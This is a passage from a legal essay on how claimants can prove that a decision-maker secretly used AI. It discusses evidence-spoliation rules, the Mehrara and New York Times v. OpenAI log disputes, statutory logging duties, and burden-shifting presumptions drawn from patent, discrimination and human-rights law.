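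If the information is permanently lost and the loss has harmed the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". These might include letting both sides tell the jury about the loss or barring the party that lost the records from relying on the ones that survive.

A court may impose the severe sanctions only if it finds that the party acted with "intent to deprive" its opponent of the information. The judge may then presume that the lost information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, dismiss the case, or give judgment against the party.

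Suppose a patient sues an insurer, and the insurer's technician forgets to turn off the automatic deletion of logs after 30 days. The patient could probably tell the jury that a log had existed, but the judge could not tell the jury to presume it was unfavourable to the insurer. The judge could give that instruction if the insurer had deleted the log to keep it from the patient.

A destroyed log, like a withheld one, may have been unfavourable for reasons other than AI use. The patient should therefore ask the court to presume that the log contained a specific entry, such as one showing that a forecasting tool had processed the patient's file.

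### Why carelessness is no longer enough

Before 2015, some federal courts allowed an adverse inference against a party that had lost evidence only through negligence. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in *Judicature*, lists the First, Second, Sixth and Ninth Circuits among these courts, along with the D.C. Circuit in at least one circumstance.

The best-known decision was *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge*, from the Second Circuit in 2002. Residential Funding had failed to produce emails from its backup tapes in time for trial and then won a verdict of $96.4 million. The appeals court told the trial judge to reconsider sanctions. It held that an adverse inference requires a "culpable state of mind", which ordinary negligence can satisfy. It reasoned that a party deprived of evidence suffers the same harm whether its opponent was malicious or careless, and that the careless party should bear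 the risk.

The committee that drafted the 2015 amendment rejected this decision by name. It reasoned that information lost by accident might have helped either side, so a presumption against the party that lost it could tip a trial in a way the information itself never would have. It also wanted to stop companies from preserving vast amounts of data for fear of sanctions. Allman (2020) quotes a passage that describes the replacement of "culpable state of mind" with "intent to deprive" as the amendment's biggest change for electronic information. The Second Circuit accepted in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025) that its old standard no longer applies to electronic information.

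The committee was right that careless loss of evidence proves little. But *Residential Funding* was also meant to decide who should bear the risk when nobody can know what the evidence would have shown. The amendment leaves most of that risk with the claimant. A deployer that keeps poor records is therefore safer than one that keeps good logs and discloses them, as long as no one can prove the poor record-keeping was deliberate.

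Other courts are less strict about intent. *Real-Time Facial Recognition, White House AI Executive Order, Failure to Preserve Video* (Campbell, Behrman and colleagues, 2026) describes *People v. Evans*, a 2025 New York case in which Rochester police stopped a driver for not wearing a seat belt and found a gun. The police had not preserved surveillance footage that might have shown whether he was wearing the seat belt. His lawyer never asked the judge to consider an adverse inference. The appeals court held that this single omission had deprived the driver of effective counsel, because one officer's inconsistent testimony was the only evidence against him at the hearing. It sent the case back so that the driver could ask for the inference.

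English civil courts have no rule as detailed as Rule 37(e). Practice directions require lawyers to warn their clients to preserve documents once litigation is in prospect, including files that a retention policy would otherwise delete. The consequences of failing to preserve documents depend largely on intent. In *Earles v Barclays Bank* (2009), the bank had failed to produce phone records and emails. The judge drew no adverse inference because he found no deliberate destruction, but he reduced the costs that the bank could recover after winning. An English claimant whose opponent carelessly lost an AI log might therefore pay less in costs after losing, but be no closer to proving that AI was used.

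### When nobody knows to ask

All of these rules depend on someone expecting a dispute. Suppose an agency refuses a woman's benefit on 1 March, its system deletes the log on 31 March, and she first complains on 15 April. If nothing before the deletion had suggested a lawsuit, the agency had no duty to preserve the log. If she learns only two years later that the agency may have used AI, it is too late to ask the agency to keep the log.

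The gap is narrower if she promptly challenges the refusal for some other reason. The agency should then expect a dispute about how it made the decision, and any record of a tool it used is relevant to that dispute, even if she has not mentioned AI. In her first letter, she can ask the agency to keep "all records of how this decision was made, including the output of any software". This wording does not require her to guess which system the agency used.

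A preservation letter cannot help if no record was ever made. For example, an employee might paste a file into a chatbot in a mode that saves no history, then retype the answer. Rule 37(e) penalizes the loss of information but does not require anyone to create it. A deployer can therefore avoid awkward evidence by choosing a system without logs long before any dispute, which leaves much less evidence of intent than deleting records after a complaint.

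### Daily deletion in *Mehrara*

Canada's immigration department used a procedure that caused records to be lost every day. In *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (Battista, 2024), Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian who had run a production business, applied for a permit to study management in British Columbia. An officer refused the application, doubting that the course made sense for her career or that she would return home. According to the permanent file, the officer had processed the application "with the assistance of Chinook 3+".

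That note was enough to prove that Chinook was used. Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel that displays applicants' details in columns and offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reports that the department maintains the tool contains no AI and makes no recommendations. But Mehrara also had to prove that Chinook had influenced the officer, and the department had deleted the spreadsheet that the officer saw.

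She could have applied for an order to produce the missing material, but she argued that this would be pointless because nothing remained to produce. Justice Michael Battista of the Federal Court thought she should have applied anyway. He considered the issue as though she had, and found the record complete without the spreadsheet.

Battista's reason was that the officer's working notes were only marginally relevant, since a court reviews the reasons an officer gave and not every thought that came before them. The notes, which a Chinook manual compared to a "post-it note", were the only part of the spreadsheet that was not also in the permanent file. Mehrara's main complaint was that the officer's reasons did not match her evidence, and the court could check this by reading both.

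The spreadsheets could also contain risk indicators. Algorithms find patterns in past cases with bad outcomes, such as misrepresentation, and a separate tool searches applications for those patterns. Matches can lead to warnings in Chinook. Battista accepted that this could raise concerns about bias. But Mehrara's permanent file recorded "N/A" for risk indicators, and the officer testified that she did not know what the indicators were.

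These findings are reasonable on the evidence, but they rest on testimony about what Chinook spreadsheets normally contain and on the department's own entry in the file. Nobody could compare either with the spreadsheet in Mehrara's case because it had been deleted. Cen and colleagues object that the court also gave too little weight to how a tool presents information. Mehrara's lawyer questioned whether an officer who sees an application as a "truncated single row of evidence" is exercising independent judgment, and the spreadsheet would have shown what was cut off.

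Mehrara also argued from human capacity, estimating how little time the officer had for each application. The court rejected the estimate because it rested on untested assumptions that the department disputed. Unlike ProPublica in its Cigna investigation, she had no internal figures.

Battista set the refusal aside anyway, because the officer had not explained why she rejected a detailed study plan, or why travelling with a child but leaving a husband behind made Mehrara less likely to return. As in *Ayinde*, the court could decide the case without determining what part the software had played. Karas and Asadi find the same approach in earlier Chinook cases. In *Raja*, the applicant lost because he could not show that the tool had caused the officer to overlook anything. In *Safarian*, the court overturned a refusal because its standard wording did not amount to a logical explanation, without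 needing proof that Chinook was to blame.

The judgment ends by warning that the department's daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", especially where risk indicators are present. But the court imposed no penalty for the deletion and did not order the department to stop. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* interprets *Mehrara* as entitling a person to know "not much at all" about the technology behind a decision.

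### The deleted data in *New York Times v. OpenAI*

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers allege that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces them. Nobody disputes that OpenAI runs ChatGPT, so the lost records matter as evidence of what the system did, not of whether anyone used it. The publishers also knew from the start which records to ask for.

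The first loss came in November 2024, when the publishers' programs and search results disappeared from one of two virtual machines that OpenAI had given their lawyers for searching its training data. Cen and colleagues report that the Times had spent more than 150 hours gathering the evidence and blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed improper handling of the machines. The training data survived, so the publishers could repeat the searches. Under Rule 37(e), the lost material would therefore count as replaceable, even though replacing it was expensive.

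The second dispute concerned ChatGPT's output logs, the records of users' conversations. In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep them. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation", but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had not answered whether it would do this without an order, and the publishers had submitted figures suggesting that the deletions were substantial. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

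Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* recounts that days later the court declined to reconsider or narrow the order. But the order applied only going forward and could not recover anything OpenAI had deleted in the 16 months since the Times sued.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which both sides agreed to, ended OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep future logs from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had listed, many of them news sites. The agreement did not change either side's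 rights or duties under Rule 37(e), so the publishers could still seek sanctions for earlier losses. OpenAI complained in an October update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the Times was still demanding the data from April to September.

Meanwhile, the parties fought over a sample of 20 million conversations. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to produce all of them, according to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text. She put off a decision on sanctions, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

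The publishers renewed their request in July 2026. Their motion, News Plaintiffs (2026), alleges that OpenAI destroyed nearly all logs of its API service and billions of ChatGPT conversations, and compressed tens of billions more. It also alleges that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after the May order, including more than a million that had been chosen for the sample but not yet produced. OpenAI replaced those and another 731,402 that it said were affected by a processing error. The publishers' expert believes the replacements skewed the sample.

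OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

Rule 37(e) would treat these alleged losses differently. Compressed logs may be slow and costly to search, but they still exist, and OpenAI's witness described how it could retrieve and decompress a sample. Deleted conversations are lost unless a copy survives elsewhere. For deletions before May 2025, the publishers have to show that OpenAI already had a duty to keep the logs. They point to the lawsuit and to a letter of 23 January 2024 in which the Times asked OpenAI to preserve the models' output.

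The news plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying. Barring the sample fits the milder part of Rule 37(e), because it stops OpenAI from benefiting from evidence that its deletions may have distorted. The finding about copying goes much further. The plaintiffs argue that the milder part permits it too, but the drafting committee warned judges not to use that part to impose measures the rule allows only after they find that a party intended to deprive another of the evidence. Rule 37(b) is a better basis for the plaintiffs' request because it does not require that intent, but it covers only disobedience to Wang's orders.

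The publishers had lawyers and a known defendant, and they sent a preservation letter less than a month after suing, but it still took them more than a year to get a preservation order. Someone who does not know that a deployer used AI has none of these advantages. The case also shows why courts hesitate to order that everything be preserved. The conversations belonged to millions of people outside the lawsuit, some of whom had chosen to delete what they wrote.

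### Duties to create and keep logs

A legislature can require logs before any dispute arises. The European Union's AI Act does this for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, which is roughly the developer, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer.

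These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and visa applications, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Systems on the market before these dates are largely exempt unless someone significantly changes their design, although public authorities must eventually make theirs comply.

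A log that satisfies Article 12 might not show whether AI was used on a particular person's file. The article requires the log to record events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in crowds. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. No such minimum applies to a recruitment tool, so its log could record errors and software updates without naming any applicant.

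Six months is also short compared with the time a claimant may have to sue. The ordinary limitation period in German civil law, for example, is three years, so a deployer could lawfully delete a log long before the claimant's deadline. Data protection law gives the deployer another reason to delete logs early, because they may contain personal information that the deployer should not keep longer than necessary.

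California requires much longer retention for employment decisions. Regulations in force since 1 October 2025 require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including inputs, outputs and any data that the employer or its supplier used to customise the system. The rules cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person to make one, so an employer cannot escape them by arguing, as State Farm does about its insurance claims, that its staff had the final say. Applicants generally have three years to complain to the state's Civil Rights Department, so the records should outlast the deadline. But California only requires employers to keep records that exist, whereas Article 12 requires a system to produce them.

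Campbell and colleagues describe a recent California law under which a police officer who writes a report with AI must keep the first draft and an audit trail "for as long as the official report is retained". A defence lawyer could compare the draft with the signed report to see what the officer changed. The comparison would be useful evidence of the AI's influence on the report, which an ordinary access log cannot provide.

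### Who can demand the logs, and what happens if they are missing

Under the AI Act, national authorities can require a provider to give them access to its logs, and deployers must cooperate with their inquiries. The Act gives the affected person no right to the logs. She has to persuade an authority to act, or sue and use a national court's disclosure rules. In California, the Civil Rights Department can demand records when it investigates a complaint, and an applicant who sues can seek them through discovery.

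An EU deployer that fails to keep its logs risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fine does not establish what the logs contained, and the AI Act does not direct courts to presume anything from missing logs. In California, failing to keep required employment records is itself unlawful, so the state can act without proving discrimination.

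A claimant may also be able to use the breach of a record-keeping rule in her own lawsuit. In *Byrnie v. Town of Cromwell* (2001), a school district had destroyed a hiring committee's ballots and notes that federal rules required it to keep. The Second Circuit held that breaking such a rule can justify an adverse inference if the rule exists to protect people like the claimant. But to get that inference for lost electronic logs in federal court, she would now need to prove that the deployer intended to deprive her of their use in the lawsuit. The 2015 committee also cautioned that a duty to keep records for some other purpose is not necessarily a duty to preserve them for a particular lawsuit.

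A duty to log AI use applies only to a deployer that used AI. A company that denies running a high-risk system will also deny that it had to keep logs, and if its denial is true, there would be no logs. The claimant must prove that the company used the system before she can prove that it breached the duty, so she cannot rely on the missing logs to prove use. Other evidence, such as an invoice for the system, could show that the company should have had logs.

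A legislature could avoid this circle by requiring every decision file to state which software the official used, whether or not AI was involved. Leaving the entry blank would then be a breach by itself, and an auditor could check whether a completed entry was true. Canada's immigration department already had part of such a system when it refused Mehrara. It deleted the spreadsheet the same day, but the line naming Chinook stayed in her file.

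## Presumptions that shift the burden of proof

A claimant who cannot get the logs, and cannot show that the deployer destroyed them on purpose, may still succeed if the law presumes the fact she needs. Under a rebuttable presumption, once the claimant proves certain basic facts, the court must treat a further fact as proved unless the opponent rebuts it. This differs from an inference, which a judge or jury may draw if the evidence persuades them.

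*Dick v. New York Life* (1959) shows how a presumption can shift the burden of proof. A man with accident insurance died of a gunshot wound, and nobody could be sure whether he had shot himself deliberately. Under North Dakota law, proof of the policy and the wound was enough for the court to presume an accident. The insurer then had to prove suicide.

The advisory committee, the House and the Senate disagreed about what effect a presumption should have under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The committee wanted it to shift the burden of persuasion, as presumptions did in North Dakota. The House wanted juries to weigh it as if it were evidence. The Senate objected to both proposals, and Congress adopted the Senate's version in 1975. Under that version, the opponent must produce some evidence against the presumed fact, but the burden of persuasion does not shift.

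This is close to what lawyers call the "bursting bubble" theory, in which a presumption vanishes once the opponent offers evidence that could support a contrary finding, even if nobody believes that evidence. The jury may still infer the presumed fact from the same basic facts, but the judge can no longer tell jurors that they may presume it. Idaho's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* follows the federal approach and requires the opponent's evidence to "permit reasonable minds to conclude that the presumed fact does not exist". North Dakota's own Rule 301 shifts the burden of persuasion, and North Dakota Courts defends this stronger effect in a note, citing the social considerations behind presumptions.

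### One dispute under both rules

In a hypothetical dispute, a landlord refuses a rental applicant within an hour. She alleges that he ran her details through an AI scoring tool, and he denies it. A statute presumes that a landlord used such a tool if he subscribes to one and refused the applicant within an hour. The applicant proves both facts. The landlord can stay silent or call his letting agent, who can testify that she read the application herself and never opened the tool.

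| What happens at trial | Only the burden of production shifts | The burden of persuasion shifts |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord offers no evidence | Tenant wins | Tenant wins |
| The judge believes the agent | Landlord wins | Landlord wins |
| The judge cannot decide whether to believe her | Landlord wins | Tenant wins |
| The judge disbelieves her | Tenant wins only if her other evidence is persuasive | Tenant wins |

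If judges could put an exact probability on every disputed fact, the third row would cover only cases at exactly 50%. In practice, a judge may finish a hearing unable to say which account is more likely, especially if the only witness works for the landlord.

In the fourth row, the agent's testimony bursts the bubble even though it is false. Suppose subscribing landlords use the tool in only 30% of their fast refusals. The tenant's remaining evidence is that 30% rate and whatever the false testimony adds. If the burden of persuasion has shifted to the landlord, the landlord should not win just by pointing to the other 70%, because the Blue Bus objection to relying on a base rate alone applies to defendants too.

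A presumption that shifts only the burden of production does little against a deployer willing to deny AI use under oath. In *Lokken*, a company witness declared that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for stays in inpatient rehabilitation facilities. That declaration alone would probably have been enough to eliminate such a presumption.

### Secret manufacturing processes

The closest legal model for undisclosed AI use comes from patent law. A patent can cover a method of making a product, but the finished product may not reveal how anyone made it, and the manufacturer's records may be abroad. Congress addressed this in 1988 with 35 U.S.C. § 295, which appears under the heading *Presumption* in the United States Code (2021). The patent owner must show two things:

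1. There is "a substantial likelihood" that the manufacturer used the patented process.
2. The patent owner "has made a reasonable effort" to find out which process the manufacturer used, and could not.

The court then presumes that the manufacturer used the patented process, and the burden of persuasion shifts to the party that denies it. Because this rule presumes use itself, it is a better model for AI cases than a rule that presumes fault or a defect.

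"Substantial likelihood" must mean something less than "more likely than not", because a patent owner who proved that much would not need the presumption. But the House committee warned in its report that the presumption "cannot be casually established". It suggested two kinds of circumstantial evidence: impurities that identify the process like a fingerprint, and proof that no other process would be economically feasible.

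Patent owners seldom use the rule. IPWatchdog's *Section 295's Potent but Overlooked Remedy in Process Patent Cases* (2020), by lawyers then defending a case under § 295, counted 47 decisions in 32 years that cited the section.

Syngenta, an agricultural chemicals company, successfully used such a presumption against Willowood, which sold a generic version of the fungicide azoxystrobin. Syngenta's patent covered making the fungicide with between 0.1 and 2 mol % of a catalyst called DABCO. Willowood got its supply from Tai He, a Chinese manufacturer whose president denied infringing.

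In *Syngenta Crop Protection, LLC v. Willowood, LLC* (2019), the evidence of substantial likelihood was mostly economic. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit recounts that Syngenta's expert thought using DABCO outside the patented range would not be commercially reasonable. Willowood's expert did not rebut this, and Willowood produced no manufacturing records. The trial judge also found that Tai He's president had "credibility issues".

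Syngenta's effort to find out how the product was made was imperfect but good enough. According to Docket Report's *Syngenta Crop Protection, LLC v. Willowood, LLC et al* (2017), Willowood said it had no written messages from the manufacturer because the two companies had talked in person, by telephone or through a chat program that saved nothing. The manufacturer's representative confirmed that production records existed but brought none to his deposition. Syngenta had not asked the manufacturer for them directly, but the judge excused this because compelling a company in China to produce documents is "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

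At trial, the jury had to decide whether the Willowood defendants had proved that the manufacturer, Tai He, did *not* use DABCO within the patented range. The jury answered no and awarded Syngenta $900,000, without finding that Tai He had used the patented process.

The verdict questions in the final judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina in *Syngenta Crop Protection, LLC v. Willowood, LLC* show how much the burden of proof can matter. On another of Syngenta's patents, the jury had to decide whether Syngenta had proved that one company carried out both steps of a process, or that the defendants had directed whoever did. The jury again answered no, and this time Syngenta lost the point. The comparison is imperfect because the two questions concerned different facts. The appeals court also later held that Syngenta had not needed to prove that point.

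### When disproving the official story is not enough

The drug company Aventis failed to trigger the same presumption in *Aventis Pharmaceuticals Inc LP v. Barr Laboratories Inc LP* (2006). It wanted a preliminary injunction against Teva, whose supplier, Amino, made the allergy drug fexofenadine. Aventis's experts said they had found traces of the chemical CPKEE, which should not have been there if Amino made the drug the way it had told regulators. Aventis also alleged that Amino had fabricated its batch records and misrepresented where its samples came from.

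The judge held that even if all of this was true, it showed at most that Amino had not used the process it described. Processes outside the patent could also leave CPKEE, and Aventis had not shown how many processes existed. If there had been only two, ruling out one would have been strong evidence that Amino had used the other. One of Aventis's experts said only that it was "possible" that Amino had used the patented process. The defendants' expert pointed out that a standard test of all the impurities together could have served as a fingerprint, but Aventis had not presented one.

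A claimant alleging AI use can easily make the same mistake, because proving that a deployer lied about how it reached a decision does not show how it actually reached it. In *Ayinde*, Mr Justice Ritchie rejected Sarah Forey's explanation but still could not say whether she had used AI.

Courts have also had to decide how much effort is reasonable. IPWatchdog describes a case in which letters to the defendants were not enough, but later sending a witness to the supplier's factories was. In another, the patent owner succeeded after written requests, factory inspections, tests of samples and depositions. A patent owner can also wait too long. In a case against J.C. Penney, a Texas court refused to let the patent owner raise § 295 at the very end of discovery because the defendant would have had no fair opportunity to respond. The Federal Circuit does uphold the shift when the patent owner has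 met the requirements for it. The National Law Review's *Customer Letter Characterizing Competitor's Patent Invalid Not Enough* describes one such case, *Creative Compounds v. Starmark*.

Congress aimed § 295 at manufacturers that American courts could not reach. Both committees thought the presumption should not apply where ordinary discovery would reveal the process. The *Aventis* judge also counted the availability of discovery against Aventis, which had already obtained extensive material from Amino that way. The main obstacle to borrowing the rule for AI cases is that most deployers are within the court's reach.

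### Why exclusive control is not enough

A simpler rule would drop the "substantial likelihood" requirement and shift the burden whenever the deployer controls the evidence. Negligence law appears to have such a rule in *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a merchant's premises onto a man in the street. He could not show what anyone had done wrong, but the court treated the accident itself as evidence of negligence.

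The doctrine normally requires that:

- the accident is of a kind that does not usually happen without negligence;
- the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused it; and
- the injured person did not bring it about.

The presumed fact is negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it took reasonable care or that something else caused the accident. The rule is justified partly because barrels rarely fall on people when merchants are careful, and partly because the merchant is better placed to find out what happened. Many American courts treat the rule as permission to infer negligence, while others treat it as a true presumption.

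The unusual accident suggests negligence, and exclusive control shows only who ought to be able to explain it. An insurer controls its claims files whether a nurse, a table of codes or an AI model decides the claims. Its control is therefore equally likely with or without AI, so it is not evidence of AI use (a likelihood ratio of 1).

The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in two railway cases. In *Mobile, J. & K.C.R. Co. v. Turnipseed* (1910), it upheld a Mississippi law that presumed negligence when a moving train injured someone. The case involved a derailment, and the railway only had to produce some evidence in reply. In *Western & Atlantic R. Co. v. Henderson* (1929), it rejected a Georgia presumption after a train hit a truck at a crossing. The Court found no rational connection between a collision alone and negligence by anyone, and Georgia had put a heavier burden on the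 railway than Mississippi had.

The committee behind Rule 301 found these decisions hard to reconcile and thought *Dick* had removed any constitutional doubt about shifting the burden of persuasion in civil cases. The distinction is still useful. A rejection letter resembles the crossing collision more than the derailment, because people have always sent rejection letters without AI.

Res ipsa loquitur also presumes negligence, not AI use. In *Bridging the Causation Gap*, a law student's dissertation, Moalim argues for using it against developers whose AI systems cause accidents through badly specified goals, unreliable models or unrepresentative training data. That could help a victim prove negligence, but only if no one disputes that an AI system was involved.

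### Opaque pay and an unexplained rejection

European discrimination law comes closer to treating a system's opacity as a reason to shift the burden of proof. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid the same basic wage to everyone in a grade and added individual supplements for flexibility, training and seniority. Employees knew what they earned but not how the company had calculated it. A union collected figures for 157 workers and found that the men earned 6.85% more on average than the women.

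In *Danfoss* (case 109/88), the European Court of Justice ruled in 1989 that an employer must prove it does not discriminate if its pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a woman shows that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees. The employer can answer by explaining how it applied its criteria, which forces it to reveal the system. The court reasoned that women would otherwise have no effective way to enforce their right to equal pay.

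To shift the burden in *Danfoss*, the union had to show a pay gap as well as an opaque pay system. It could measure the gap without understanding the system. A claimant who suspects a biased algorithm could do something similar by collecting results from many applicants.

EU directives now contain a general version of the rule. Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate.

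Galina Meister, a Russian-born software developer in Germany, tested how far an employer's silence could help establish those facts. In 2006 she applied twice to Speech Design, which rejected her both times without an interview or an explanation. She suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and ethnic origin, and wanted to see the successful candidate's file.

In *Meister* (C-415/10), the EU Court of Justice held in 2012 that the anti-discrimination directives gave a rejected job applicant no right to find out whether the company had hired someone else. But a national court could count the company's refusal to give any information as one factor in deciding whether to presume discrimination. It could also consider that the company, Speech Design, did not dispute her expertise and had twice declined to interview her. Germany's Federal Labour Court dismissed her claim in 2013. Under *Efobi*,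 British tribunals disregard the employer's explanation when deciding whether the burden of proof shifts, but they may still draw an inference from a witness's absence.

In both cases, the presumption covers discrimination but not the method used. Nobody disputed that Danfoss ran its pay system. An applicant with good evidence of discrimination may therefore win without learning whether AI rejected her. Proving that a lawful and accurate program rejected her would help her less. But the directives do not help someone whose only complaint is that a company hid its use of AI.

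### Events that only the state can explain

Human rights courts apply a stronger rule to deaths in custody. In *Salman v. Turkey* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights considered the death in custody of Agit Salman, who was apparently healthy when Turkish police detained him. He had a broken breastbone, a bruised chest and injuries to his left foot and ankle. The government said the stress of his arrest had caused a heart attack and that officers had broken the bone while trying to revive him. A Turkish court had acquitted the officers for lack of evidence.

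The European court normally requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but it accepts unrebutted presumptions of fact as part of that proof. If events lie "wholly, or in large part, within the exclusive knowledge of the authorities", as they do in custody, an injury or death creates a strong presumption against the state. The state must then give a "satisfactory and convincing explanation". In a case against Turkey, the court preferred the evidence of two professors who thought that a blow to the chest had probably caused both a bruise and a fracture, and it held Turkey responsible for the death.

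This rule goes further than *Corfu Channel*, where Albania's exclusive control did not shift the burden. Police have a duty to protect the people they detain, but most deployers owe no such duty to the people they assess. The rule also requires more than exclusive knowledge. Salman's widow could show that he was well when the police took him and died soon afterwards. Judges still disagree about how far the rule extends. Strasbourg Observers (2023) describes a case in which Judge Gnatovskyy would have applied it but the majority did not.

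The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has applied similar reasoning to missing evidence. The Icelandic Human Rights Centre's *Positive Obligations Imposed by the Right to Life* quotes the court's rule that a state cannot rely on a complainant's lack of proof when that proof "cannot be obtained without the State's cooperation". The court has also put the burden on a government for evidence it should have had if it had been diligent, whereas carelessness would not be enough under Rule 37(e).

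*El-Masri v. Macedonia* (2012) is closer to a dispute over AI use than *Salman* is, because the government denied the detention, which everyone accepted in *Salman*. Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, said that Macedonian agents had held him in a hotel for 23 days and handed him to the CIA. Flight records and a statement by a former interior minister, among other evidence, supported his account. The European court treated this as enough to shift the burden to the government, which had no convincing answer. El-Masri had to present serious evidence of the disputed event before the state's control of the facts counted against it.

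### A rejected applicant who suspects AI screening

The § 295 test has never applied to hiring, but a legislature could adapt it. Suppose a woman applies for a job at 2:04 on a Sunday morning and receives a rejection eight minutes later. The employer says no AI was involved. Under the adapted test, she would need to define the presumed fact as precisely as Syngenta did, for example as "An AI system scored or ranked this application before the employer rejected it."

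The speed alone would not show a substantial likelihood. It suggests automation, but a simple filter could have rejected her because she answered "no" to a question about a licence. This is the CPKEE problem again, since the evidence fits the alleged process and at least one innocent alternative. She could add evidence that separates them:

- She answered every yes-or-no question in the way the employer wanted, so a simple filter had no reason to reject her.
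- Two applications with identical answers but differently worded work histories received different results within minutes.
- The employer pays for a recruitment product whose documentation says that it ranks applicants with a trained model, and a former recruiter remembers the company turning that feature on.

An example with invented figures shows when the presumption would change the result. If 20% of comparable employers use AI screening, the prior odds that this employer used it are 1 to 4. Evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. The applicant would lose under the ordinary civil standard, but a judge could reasonably call 43% a substantial likelihood, so under the adapted rule the employer would have to prove that it did not use AI on her application. If her only evidence were the fast rejection, with a likelihood ratio of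 1.5, the probability would be about 27%, and a judge who took the House committee's warning seriously should refuse to apply the presumption.

A reasonable effort would begin with a letter asking whether any software scored, ranked or filtered her application and, if so, which product. Because letters alone may not be enough, she should also ask the software supplier and use any legal right to see her data. If she sues, she should promptly request the application's processing history and question the recruiter under oath, but she should not have to demand source code.

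She would meet the other half of the requirement only if these steps failed to give an answer. If the employer produced a complete history, the court would not need a presumption. If it defied an order, the court could impose sanctions. The presumption would matter most where the employer kept no history, lost it without bad intent, or relied on a supplier beyond the court's reach. It should also apply if a judge refused her request because she could not yet show that AI was involved. Otherwise the Catch-22 that denied her access would also deny her the remedy.

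Even if she won on this point, the court would presume only that the system scored her application. She would still have to show that the score affected the rejection.

### Who should carry the burden

The basic argument for shifting the burden is that one party can get the evidence more easily than the other. In *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) want the burden to fall on the party with "unique and low-cost access" to the decisive evidence. Their proposal concerns AI models trained on the output of an earlier model. If a court has held that the earlier model's training infringed copyright, they would presume that models "principally derived" from it are tainted too, and make their developers prove an independent and lawful origin. But a claimant may need the developer's records to show that one model derives from another, so invoking the presumption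 can raise the same problem of access to evidence.

Suppose an employer can look up an application's history for $500, while an applicant would have to spend $50,000 to reconstruct it. Putting the burden on the employer saves $49,500 per claim, but it may also lead more people to sue. If 20 applicants would have sued under the original rule, at a total cost of $1 million, shifting the burden would cost more overall if it brought in more than 2,000 claims, although it might still give more people a correct answer.

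Shifting the burden also gives deployers a reason to keep good records, which Rule 37(e) largely fails to do. If a deployer has to prove that it did not use AI, poor records weaken its own case. Not having saved its chats did not help Willowood once the burden had shifted.

One objection is that the rule would encourage weak claims. How serious this is depends on the trigger. Suppose 1,000 rejected applicants sue, and employers used AI on 200 of their applications. Suppose also that no employer that used AI can prove it did not, and that half of those that did not use it lack the records to prove it. A trigger based on exclusive control catches everyone. A substantial-likelihood test might catch 90% of the AI cases and 15% of the others:

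| Trigger | Correct findings of AI use | Wrong findings of AI use | Share of findings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive control only | 200 | 400 | 33% |
| Substantial likelihood | 180 | 60 | 75% |

If no applicant could prove AI use without a presumption, the ordinary burden would produce no false findings of AI use but would miss all 200 real cases. The presumption would add 180 true findings and 60 false ones, and whether that is justified depends on the consequences of a finding. With these numbers, a duty to explain the decision is easier to justify than a large award of damages.

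Settlement pressure is harder to deal with, because it affects cases that never reach a judge. An employer that would spend $30,000 proving its innocence may pay a claimant $15,000 to drop the claim, whether or not it used AI. In a class action, the risk of losing thousands of claims at once raises the settlement price further. It helps to require the claimant to show a substantial likelihood of AI use before the burden shifts, and to let the judge decide that question early. But § 295 also requires the claimant to investigate first, and that investigation is expensive for the other side. Confidential inspection by a neutral expert could reduce that expense.

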